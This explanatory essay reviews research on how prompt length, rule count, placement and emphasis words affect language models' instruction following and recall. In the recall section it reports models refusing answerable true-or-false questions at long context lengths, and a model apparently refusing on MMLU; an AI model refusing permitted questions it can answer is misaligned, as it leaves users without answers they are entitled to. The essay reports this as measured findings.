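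A reminder gives the instruction more tokens, puts it closer to the reply and makes it the latest request, so even if the reminder works, we can't tell whether dilution caused the drift.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the company's main programming interface now puts top-level instructions after the conversation instead of before it, which keeps them close to the reply however long the conversation becomes. But developers who want to save money by caching their standing instructions still have to put them at the beginning, before the conversation.

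## Longer prompts with the same instructions

When developers lengthen a system prompt, they almost always change what it asks for too, so a worse result may come from the new rules rather than the length. To isolate length, researchers keep the task fixed and add irrelevant text. Most of these experiments use questions about documents, so it is less certain that their results apply to rules in a system prompt.

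### Where the 3,000-token figure comes from

The claim that quality falls at about 3,000 tokens probably comes from *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024), which used 300 true-or-false questions that each required two facts. For example, one paragraph might say that a man was in a certain living room and another that the room had a marble floor, and the question would ask whether the man was in a room with a marble floor. The two paragraphs took up about 250 tokens. Added irrelevant text brought the total to about 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens.

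Average accuracy across GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mistral Medium and Mixtral 8x7B fell from 92% on the shortest texts to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would give 50%, so their advantage over guessing shrank by more than half.

But 3,000 tokens was just the length of the longest text in the experiment. Accuracy was already falling beyond 500 tokens, and the results show no threshold at 3,000. At that length, over 90% of the text was irrelevant to the question, which is unlikely to be true of a system prompt.

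Padding the prompt with excerpts from books usually lowered accuracy more than padding it with paragraphs from other questions of the same type. If padding lowered accuracy by competing for attention, we might expect the opposite, since similar paragraphs should get attention scores closer to those of the relevant ones. Accuracy still fell when the padding consisted only of copies of the two relevant paragraphs, though for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell less than with irrelevant text.

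As the texts grew, models more often broke the instruction to answer only true or false, replying instead that they didn't have enough information. That instruction was the last line of the prompt, so it was no farther from the answer in longer texts. More likely, the models failed to find or combine the facts. When Levy and colleagues asked for reasoning before the answer, models also gave the answer first more often in longer texts, and those answers were more likely to be wrong.

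All five models are now several generations old. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded a Korean spelling test to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. The Gemini models' scores stayed fairly stable, but some other models were much more sensitive to the padding, especially when it was in English.

### Recall in newer models

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested recall at far greater lengths. Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 imaginary star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each model received between 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of it, then answered questions such as the name of a system's star.

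Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models answered 98% to 100% of these questions correctly on prompts of up to 64,000 tokens. The 2024 models averaged 68% at less than a twentieth of that length, but their questions required combining two facts, which is harder than looking up one.

Beyond 64,000 tokens, the results depended on the model and on how Eliav formatted the text. At the 128,000-token level, Claude Haiku scored 87% when the facts were in tables but 38% when the same facts were in plain text, even though the plain version was shorter, at about 94,000 tokens. At the 512,000-token level, Claude Sonnet's scores ranged from 67% to 87%, with plain text doing best. Gemini never scored below 90%. Each score comes from only 20 questions, asked three times each.

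Models also began to refuse questions they might have been able to answer. Eliav gave them a false statement, such as one with the wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was true. The table shows how often three of the models refused.

| Tokens in the context | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 16,000 | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| 64,000 | 70% | 32% | 0.4% |
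| 128,000 | 90% | 22% | 4% |
| 256,000 | not tested | 58% | 35% |
| 512,000 | not tested | 79% | 25% |

At 64,000 tokens, Claude Haiku refused most of these questions but still answered direct questions about the same encyclopedia almost perfectly, so the refusals don't show that it had lost access to the facts. The models rarely agreed with a false statement and never invented a fact in 5,760 attempts, so a developer who checked only for wrong answers would miss most of the failures.

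*Context Rot* (2025), the best-known report on this subject, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was published by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. In one experiment, Chroma hid a sentence in a long collection of essays or scientific papers and asked the models a question that the sentence answered. Performance fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning.

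For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one misleading sentence gave advice from a college professor instead. Adding one such sentence lowered performance, adding four lowered it further, and the effect grew with length. This fits the arithmetic of dilution, in which one close competitor can take more attention weight from a token than thousands of neutral tokens can.

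It is harder to explain why all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into a random order. The shuffled text had the same sentences and the same length, so token count alone can't predict how much the surrounding text hurts performance.

Chroma also asked models questions about past conversations, giving them either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the history didn't contain the dates it needed, though it did. But the short version left out more than 99% of the text, and someone had already picked out the relevant parts. A developer can't use this comparison to predict the effect of cutting a 4,000-token system prompt in half.

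### Failing to use a fact the model can find

A model could fail on a long text because it can't find the relevant facts or because it finds them and then reasons badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into a description and a final question, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. They had the model recite the problem word for word in one run and solve it in another.

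On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B recited 97% of the problems perfectly both with and without 30,000 tokens of essays in between, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when the essays were added. Mistral 7B's recitation score on the same test fell by 29 points, so retrieval wasn't always as good as the paper's title suggests. The recitation runs also show only that a model can find the text when told to, and it may not have done so while solving the problem.

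The team then made the added text less distracting by replacing the essays with blank space. In another version, they masked the added tokens, blocking all attention to them. The table shows how many percentage points Llama lost with 30,000 added tokens. The first task was to add three numbers from a list of 50, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | Score without added tokens | Essays in between | Blank space in between | Masked tokens in between | Blank space before the problem |
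|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 96–97% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| GSM8K | 86–88% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| MMLU | 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Coding | 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

The masked version is the most informative about dilution because masked tokens receive no attention weight and so can't cause it. Only the distance between the problem's description and the final question changes. Llama still lost 20 to 50 points, so a longer prompt can do serious harm without any dilution. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models less able to handle some positions than others. But a prompt with a masked gap is an unusual input, and the gap itself may cause some of the loss.

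In the last column, the blank space comes before the whole problem, so the description and the question stay next to each other, but the blank tokens can still take attention from both. Llama lost 7 to 20 points. Dilution could explain this loss, but the team didn't measure attention weights.

Larger commercial models did much better with blank space in between. GPT-4o lost no more than 7 points on any of the four tasks at 30,000 tokens, and Gemini 2.0 lost no more than 4 and improved on GSM8K. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the model was probably refusing to answer or using a format the scoring program didn't recognize.

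Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the copy. When the original prompt included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method works only if the model can find the relevant text.

### Shorter reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested how irrelevant text affects that reasoning. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each of 400 mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a separate condition without the plays, they gave the model two unrelated problems at once.

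| Model | Accuracy, one problem | Accuracy, with Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning with Shakespeare | Accuracy, two problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% | 52.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% | 65.0% |

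Every model reasoned less and did worse with the added text. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs gave almost the same results in the two models tested this way. But one extra problem harmed four of the five models more than 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare did, and harmed the fifth equally. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports a similar pattern with many small items in one prompt. Padding each item from about 136 tokens to 326 made little difference when the number of items stayed the same.

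In the reasoning that the team read, Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays only briefly and dismissed them as irrelevant, so the models don't seem to have confused the plays with the problem. Qwen3-32B found its first possible answer about as quickly as usual, but then spent much less time checking it.

To test whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text in the prompt, 26% with 128 irrelevant tokens and 46% with 16,000. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop. The model also expressed more confidence in the same unfinished solution when the prompt was longer.

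Forcing a model to check its work helped, and it helped more when the irrelevant text was removed first. Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% when the team made it check its answer with the plays still in the prompt, and to 71.8% when they removed the plays first. Prompts that asked for maximum effort did not stop the reasoning from getting shorter.

The team then trained a small model on examples with irrelevant text. Its reasoning stayed almost as long as usual with 32,000 added tokens, but its accuracy on an easier set of problems still fell by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 points before this training. So shorter reasoning is probably not the only cause of the lower accuracy. The team didn't examine the models' internals in these experiments, so the results can't show whether dilution contributes.

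### Where the relevant text stands

How a model treats a token depends partly on the token's position, which the simple arithmetic of dilution ignores. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), which gave models a question and several documents, only one containing the answer, and varied where that document appeared. Accuracy was highest when it came near the start or the end and lowest when it came in the middle.

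Later tests often found a pattern other than a U-shape. Levy and colleagues found that accuracy was often highest when the relevant paragraphs came last, and only some of their models did worse when they were in the middle. Chroma tried 11 positions for its hidden sentence and found no notable difference between them. But when Chroma asked models to copy a long list of one repeated word with a single different word in it, they placed the different word most accurately when it came near the beginning. The effect of position thus depends on the task, and it is not safe to assume a U-shape for a current model.

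Even if the U-shape did hold, rules in the middle of a system prompt wouldn't necessarily be followed less reliably. If a rule is halfway through a 4,000-token prompt and 50,000 tokens of conversation follow, the rule is less than 4% of the way into the context, near the favored beginning. It is in the middle of the context only while the conversation is short.

There is less evidence on where to put instructions than on where to put facts. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested instructions about how a model should carry out its work. Models followed the same instructions 26% of the time when they were in a tool description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. Placement explained about 9% of the variation in compliance, and the instruction's content about 36%. In Eliav's experiment on the number of rules, moving a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message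 helped two of five models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the other.

Since GPT-6.2, top-level instructions have come after the conversation. OpenAI recommends them for guidance that applies only to the current request and doesn't say that the new position makes the model more likely to follow them, so this change doesn't settle the matter either.

### From facts to rules

Most of the experiments in this section test whether a model can use a fact or solve a problem. Obeying a rule is different in ways that suggest rules could be more fragile. A question about a star's name points directly to the sentence that contains it, but a rule against promising refund dates has to take effect when a customer asks "Where is my money?", which shares no words with the rule. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) similarly distinguishes an answer to a query from a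 rule that always applies. Chroma found that performance falls faster when the question and the hidden sentence are less alike, which gives some reason to worry about such rules.

Other differences suggest the opposite. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a rule may stand out more than one invented fact among thousands of similar ones. The rest of a system prompt also usually concerns the same product, whereas Shakespeare is unrelated to a mathematics problem. Some rules, such as answering in French, also get easier to follow once a reply has begun.

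A direct test would put one rule in a system prompt, add neutral text around it, and measure how often a current model obeys. None of these studies did exactly that. The closest is a small experiment in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The team tested Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on multi-turn conversations that required it to call software tools. They had written a longer system prompt that greatly improved its score. To check whether the extra length was responsible, they also tried the original prompt pasted in twice, and a version of the new prompt with only two of its four added instructions.

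| System prompt | Average input length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 228 | 22.9 |
| Original, pasted in twice | 452 | 23.6 |
| Two added instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| Four added instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Doubling the prompt's length changed the score by 0.7 points. These are single runs, and scores on this test can vary by up to about 3 points between runs, so the change is well within that variation. The two longest prompts were almost the same length, but their scores differed by 14 points. The gain from the added instructions held up across repeated runs, which averaged 22.7 for the original prompt and 37.2 for the full new one.

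One of the added instructions told the model to stop and summarize once a tool call had done what the user wanted. Another told it to check each tool's description and required fields. Both instructions address mistakes a model could easily make in such a task, which may be why about 75 extra tokens produced most of the gain.

The experiment is good evidence that longer prompts aren't always worse, but it is a weak test of dilution. A second copy of an instruction competes with the first for attention, but it contains the same information. If a head spread its attention evenly over the prompt, the two copies together would receive as much as the single copy did. Adding unrelated text would have been a harder test, and 452 tokens is still a very short prompt.

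Liu and colleagues' new prompt also changed the required format for tool calls, from a bracketed list of functions to JSON between tags. Some of the 14 points may therefore come from a format that suited the model better, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the added instructions.

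## More instructions in one prompt

A system prompt with 80 rules is longer than one with 10, and it also gives the model 70 more rules to break. Suppose a model obeys each rule 97% of the time, whatever else the prompt contains, and breaks rules independently of one another. With 10 rules, it obeys all of them in 74% of its answers. With 80 rules, that figure falls to 9%, and with 160 it falls to 0.8%, even though the model is no more likely to break any given rule.

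A collapse like this therefore doesn't show dilution. Only a drop in how often the model follows each rule as rules are added would show that they weaken one another, and even that could have causes other than attention.

All-or-nothing scores drop similarly when the number of rules hardly changes. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that GPT-5 passed 95.9% of IFEval's prompts, which have one to three rules each. They then generated ten close variants of every prompt, for example asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400, and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell to about 78%.

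### From 10 rules to 160

Eliav, who tested recall with an encyclopedia, also asked the same five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. Every prompt set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The remaining rules required or banned particular words.

The last two columns of the table give the adherence per rule that would produce the observed result if all rules were equally hard and failures were independent.

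| Model | Perfect at 10 rules | At 20 | At 40 | At 80 | Implied rate per rule at 10 | Implied rate per rule at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 98.4% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 96.8% | 94.4% |
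| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 94.8% | 94.3% |

No model wrote a single perfect essay with 120 or 160 rules.

For Qwen 27B, multiplication explains nearly all of the early decline. If its adherence per rule had stayed the same, its perfect-response rate would have fallen from 59% at 10 rules to 12% at 40, and the actual figure was 9%. Multiplication explains much less of Claude Sonnet 5's decline. The same calculation predicts a rate of 77% at 40 rules, but the actual rate was 24%. Its implied adherence per rule fell by only three percentage points, which means it broke a given rule more than five times as often at 40 rules as at 10.

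These implied rates are rough because the mix of rules changes. The five fixed rules are harder than the others, and they make up half of a 10-rule prompt but only 3% of a 160-rule one. Eliav reports perfect responses instead of average adherence for this reason. But Eliav also checked how often models met all five fixed rules, and that rate was also at or near zero by 80 rules. Multiplying per-rule rates across more rules can't explain that drop, since the count stayed at five. The added rules must have made at least one of the five much harder to meet. The word-count range is an obvious candidate, because every required word takes up space in a short essay.

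### Adherence per rule in short prompts

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, separated the two effects more directly. They gave models the same writing tasks with one to ten rules and the same programming tasks with one to six, choosing rules that didn't conflict. They tried to predict how often a model would obey all the rules by multiplying its success rates on the individual ones.

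Multiplying the success rates of ten writing rules accurately predicts how often a model follows all ten, but only if each rate is measured with the other nine rules in the prompt, which gives lower rates. Predictions based on these rates missed by only 2 percentage points, compared with an average of 34 points when each rule's rate was measured on its own.

The size of that drop varied widely between rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code under a maximum length 97% of the time when this was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. Two of the other rules required a standard licence notice and explanatory text inside each function. Either could easily produce long lines, though Harada and colleagues don't say whether this was the cause.

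Newer models show the same decline. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on up to 12 rules. On average, the models followed a single rule 72% of the time, and each added rule multiplied the rate per rule by about 0.92. With eight rules, they followed 41% of the rules on average and met all eight only 5.7% of the time.

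Some of this decline came from the test's output limit, which reasoning could use up before the model finished its answer. With a larger limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate per rule still fell, but by 12% with each added rule instead of 27%.

These prompts are very short. Vasileva's example with four rules is about 50 words long, so twelve rules would take perhaps 150. In the previous section, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare lowered the models' scores on mathematics problems by between 2.5 and 10 points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a few sentences of rules can evidently do more harm than a lot of irrelevant text.

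### Up to 500 keywords, and then 5,000

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) ran IFScale, the best-known experiment on rule count, on 20 models. They asked for a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, such as "accountability", and repeated each test five times. Because every rule has the same form, the results directly measure how often the models follow a rule.

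| Model | 10 rules | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three ways accuracy declined as they added rules. The two strongest models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed almost perfect until at least 150 rules, and then their accuracy fell steeply. GPT-4.1's accuracy declined at a fairly steady rate. The weakest models' accuracy fell quickly from the start and levelled off at around 7% to 15%.

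That last shape may have a simpler explanation than dilution, although it does look as if each rule's share shrinks as the list grows. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 of 50 keywords, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 42 of 500, and it took roughly the same time to write each report. It may just have written reports of its usual length, which had room for about 40 keywords however many the prompt asked for.

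Later models do far better. The most recent figures are in a 2026 post by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, titled *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. Arize first repeated the original test on three of the older models and got similar curves. The newer models still included every keyword at 500, so Arize built a list of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss keywords at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords at every length up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. The sample was small, with 92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total.

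Vasileva also tested GPT-5.5, which obeyed only 80% of rules on average in prompts with at most 12 rules. How many rules a model can follow depends so much on the kind of rule that there is no general answer.

### Order, placement and format

In IFScale, models were more likely to miss keywords near the end of the list. At 100 rules, GPT-4.1 mini missed keywords in the last third 3.4 times as often as in the first third. The bias was usually strongest at 150 to 200 rules and mostly faded beyond 300, when models were missing keywords throughout the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues take the bias as a sign of limits on attention, but they didn't measure attention. A model that works through the list in order and finishes its report too early would show the same bias.

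Whether order matters is less clear for short lists. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt and found almost no relation between a rule's position and whether it was followed. Capital One's *Deconstructing instruction-following* tested five models on up to 20 constraints and reported that position did matter.

Moving Eliav's 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message had mixed effects, ranging from a gain of 6.6 points in adherence for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a loss of 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The system prompt was then empty and the rules still came before the task, so their distance from the answer hardly changed. The experiment mostly tests whether a model treats the two roles differently, and evidently some models follow rules more closely in the system prompt and others in the user's message.

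The format of the rules usually made little difference. Eliav presented them as plain text, prose, a table, or Markdown, which marks headings and lists with symbols. At 40 and 80 rules, four of the five models stayed within 2.5 points of their plain-text adherence in every format. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 18 points lower with prose than with plain text at 40 rules. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like private notes checking the rules.

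Markdown made Eliav's encyclopedia 26% longer than plain text, and tables made it 37% longer. If the lists of rules grew by a similar amount, most of the models performed almost as well despite the extra tokens.

### Attention, conflict or planning

Models follow each rule less reliably as the number of rules grows. The cause could be diluted attention, conflicting rules, or the difficulty of writing one answer that meets many demands.

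Conflicting rules can greatly reduce the share of instructions a model follows. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random sets of up to 20 rules from a pool of 22, without removing impossible combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of rules when given one at a time and 60% when given 20 together. GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. The pool included a rule to output valid JSON, which can't be met together with nine of the others. A 20-rule prompt would usually contain the JSON rule and about eight of those nine, so a model that produced JSON could follow at most about 12 of the 20, however well it attended to the prompt.

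Randomly chosen rules quickly become impossible to follow together as their number grows. When Vasileva drew random sets of 12 rules, a program rejected about 98% of the sets as incompatible. A developer who adds rules one at a time has no such program to check for conflicts.

But Vasileva, like Harada and colleagues, tested only compatible rules and still found a decline. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found the same in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, where Llama 3.3 70B followed 88% of its rules when it had two and 66% when it had ten. They blame the decline partly on "soft conflicts", pairs of rules that are hard but possible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating a word.

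Their evidence is weaker than it looks. To measure these conflicts, they tested the rules in pairs and counted the answers that broke at least one. The score rose from 0.24 for two-rule prompts to 2.03 for ten-rule prompts. But the score is the total number of failures across all pairs divided by the number of rules, so it rises with the number of other rules each rule is paired with, even if the pairs are no harder. Dividing the score by that number gives 0.24 for two rules and 0.23 for ten. The average pair was therefore no harder in the longer prompts, though each rule did have nine others to clash with instead of one. The count also includes rules that the model would have broken even without a conflict.

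The difficulty of planning and carrying out the answer, unlike dilution, explains why some rules suffer much more than others. In Vasileva's tests, models always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so only 40% of the time across all prompts. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule and 90% of the time across all prompts. Both rules take one short sentence to state, so they should lose attention at similar rates. But a paragraph count constrains the whole answer, and many other rules affect how the model divides up its text.

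Telling models to write a plan first made no consistent difference in the three models Vasileva tried. This is some evidence that planning isn't the bottleneck, unless the models were already planning as well as they could. Revising helped a little more. When Elder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite its first answer five times and let a model choose the best version, adherence at ten rules rose from 66% to 70%. Choosing from five fresh answers helped less. A revision prompt is longer than the original because it contains the draft as well as the rules, but correcting a violation may be easier than following every rule on the first attempt.

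Diluted attention is the hardest of the three to test, because none of these studies measured attention weights. It probably contributes, since SpotLight raised perfect-response rates on IFEval by changing only how the model's attention was distributed. But if competition between similar instructions were the main problem, thousands of nearly identical keyword rules should be close to the worst case, and GPT-5.5 followed them almost perfectly.

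Anand and Chattaraj also lengthened their 20-rule prompts without adding rules. GPT-5-mini's adherence rose by one point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by three, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 63% to 49%. Just sorting the same rules by category lowered Sonnet's adherence to 50%, so its drop with the longer prompts may not be due to dilution.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering usually helps. In Harada and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. R1 went through the rules one by one in its reasoning. On IFScale, increasing o3's reasoning effort from medium to high raised its adherence from 92% to 98% at 250 rules and from 52% to 63% at 500. But at 500 rules, Claude Sonnet 4 included 43% of the keywords without reasoning and 40% with it.

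When a model restates its rules while reasoning, it puts new copies of them close to the answer, much as a reminder does. The improvement from reasoning could come from those copies, from better planning or from both, and these experiments don't separate the two. On the simplest account of dilution, reasoning should make results worse because it adds tokens.

A model can also run out of tokens for reasoning, or reason less. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth of Vasileva's 15 models with a limit of 4,096 output tokens and second with a limit of 16,384. Arize reports that beyond 5,000 keywords, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole token allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. On IFScale, o4-mini took 12 seconds to respond at 10 rules, 436 seconds at 250 and only 29 seconds at 500, while its adherence dropped from 87% at 250 to 34% at 500. Response time is only a rough guide to how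 much a model reasons, but o4-mini seems to have reasoned much less at 500 rules than at 250.

### Keyword rules and real system prompts

Prompts for real agents have many more words per rule than lists of keywords do. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, or roughly 145 words per constraint, whereas an IFScale rule has about five. In *OctoBench* (2026), which tests coding agents, each task averages 33 requirements to check, drawn from several sources of instructions. Both averages are well below the hundreds of simultaneous rules in a long keyword list.

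Keyword rules are also unusually easy. They contain the exact word the model has to write, they always apply, and using the word once is enough. In Vasileva's tests, rules to include or avoid certain words held up better than most others as prompts grew. Success with 5,000 keywords therefore doesn't mean that a model could follow 5,000 business policies. But keyword rules are harder in one respect, because each one takes up space in the answer, unlike a rule such as "never promise a refund date". Vasileva's rules, by contrast, can be unusually hard. Some require hidden messages or sentences that correctly state their own word count, which few products would need.

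The biggest difference is that most rules in a real system prompt don't apply to most requests. If a customer asks about opening hours, the refund rules don't apply, and the model is unlikely to break them. If a model obeys each rule 97% of the time and only 10 of 80 rules apply to a request, it will give a perfect answer in 74% of cases, compared with 9% if all 80 applied. This assumes it doesn't apply any of the other 70 by mistake.

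## Capital letters, CRITICAL and MUST

A developer who can't remove any of 80 rules will often put the important ones in capitals or label them CRITICAL. According to popular advice, this works because it restores attention that the rules have lost to the surrounding text. People use "emphasis" to mean three different things, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

Typography, such as capitals, asterisks or tags, changes only how a rule looks. Words of importance or obligation, such as CRITICAL, MUST and NEVER, change how strict the rule sounds and sometimes what it means. For example, changing "recommends" to "requires" in a rule about a supplier removes a choice. A priority statement determines which rule applies when two conflict, which the model might otherwise have to guess. Prompts often mix these, so a developer who adds "CRITICAL: You MUST" and sees a change in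 behavior can't tell whether the capitals, the word "critical" or the word "must" caused it.

### Marked text and attention

Very few studies have measured attention and results together. In *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024), Shaier, Hunter, and von der Wense gave nine language models a passage and a question about it. They marked the passage, the question, or both with asterisks, quotation marks, or tags containing the word "mark" or "emphasize". They also tried PASTA, the attention-steering method described earlier, on four of the models.

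Across those four models and three sets of questions, average accuracy was 43.2% without emphasis and 47.3% with it. Steering averaged 49.4%, the "emphasize" tags 48.7% and asterisks only 43.7%. Simply putting the passage before the question, with no marking, helped more than any of these, raising average accuracy from 36.4% to 49.9%.

Text order may also explain some of the largest gains from marking. When the question came first, GPT-J answered 33.3% of one set of questions correctly. "Emphasize" tags around the passage raised this to 69.0%, while asterisks lowered it to 26.9%. But when the passage came first, GPT-J scored 64.5% without any marking. A 13-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. With the question first, quotation marks around the passage raised its score from 28.4% to 55.0%. With the passage first, it scored 58.6% unmarked and 60.8% with the best marker. Most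 of these models were not trained as chat assistants, so when a prompt ended with a passage, they may have tended to continue it. A closing tag or quotation mark may have helped by signalling the end of the passage rather than by emphasizing it.

The team measured attention in only two sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They averaged the attention weights on the marked text across all heads and layers. The table shows the results for marked passages when the question came first.

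| Marker around the passage | GPT-2 Large, average weight | GPT-2 Large, accuracy | GPT-2 XL, average weight | GPT-2 XL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not measured | 34.0% | not measured | 28.0% |
| Asterisks | 0.41% | 44.9% | 0.39% | 31.0% |
| Quotation marks | 0.94% | 41.2% | 0.95% | 35.8% |
| "Mark" tags | 0.88% | 46.1% | 0.89% | 43.3% |
| "Emphasize" tags | 0.84% | 46.7% | 0.85% | 42.3% |

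Shaier and colleagues found no clear pattern linking attention to accuracy. In GPT-2 Large, attention was more than twice as high with quotation marks as with asterisks, but accuracy was lower. When they marked the question instead, that model's accuracy was lowest with asterisks (22.1%), even though no other marker had a higher attention weight.

The experiment didn't measure attention on unmarked text, so it can't show whether emphasis moved attention at all. Averaging over every head could also hide a few heads that did respond. The only direct measurement here therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that emphasis works by regaining lost attention.

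There is even less evidence about capital letters. Neither the experiments in this section nor the eviction tests described earlier compared the same rule in capitals and lowercase.

### "Must", "should" and "recommends"

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested words of obligation in a simulated purchasing assistant. The system prompt described the assistant's job and included a note from the legal department about an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. An employee then asked which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The two suppliers with the relevant certificate charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week to deliver. The other three charged about $3,000 and took two or three days. An answer counted as compliant if it recommended a certified supplier.

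The team wrote the regulation with seven different verbs and ran each version 25 times on each of twelve models. In the table, the "must" group includes "requires" and "mandates", the "should" group includes "expects", and the "recommend" group includes "encourages". The prompts behind these figures did not mention a fine.

| Model | Must | Should | Recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
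| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 94% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| Average of all twelve | 96% | 93% | 63% |

Replacing "must" with "should" lowered average compliance by less than four points, while replacing "should" with "recommend" lowered it by about 30 points. Grok always chose a certified supplier when the state "expects" companies to use one, but did so 8% of the time when the state "recommends" it.

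A recommendation is optional, so an assistant told to watch costs can reasonably pick the cheaper supplier, and the large drop isn't really a failure to follow instructions. Comparing "must" with "should" is a better test of emphasis, but most models already complied with "should" almost every time, so they had little room to improve.

The stronger words made more difference when something in the prompt weakened the rule. In another version, the legal department's note said that an audit was unlikely but possible and that the fine would be $2,400, far less than the savings if the company was rarely caught. Average compliance was then 84% with "must", 77% with "should" and 61% with "recommend". Gemini had complied every time with "must" alone, but with the note added it complied 33% of the time with "must" and 10% with "should". The note therefore lowered Gemini's compliance far more than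 the stronger verb raised it.

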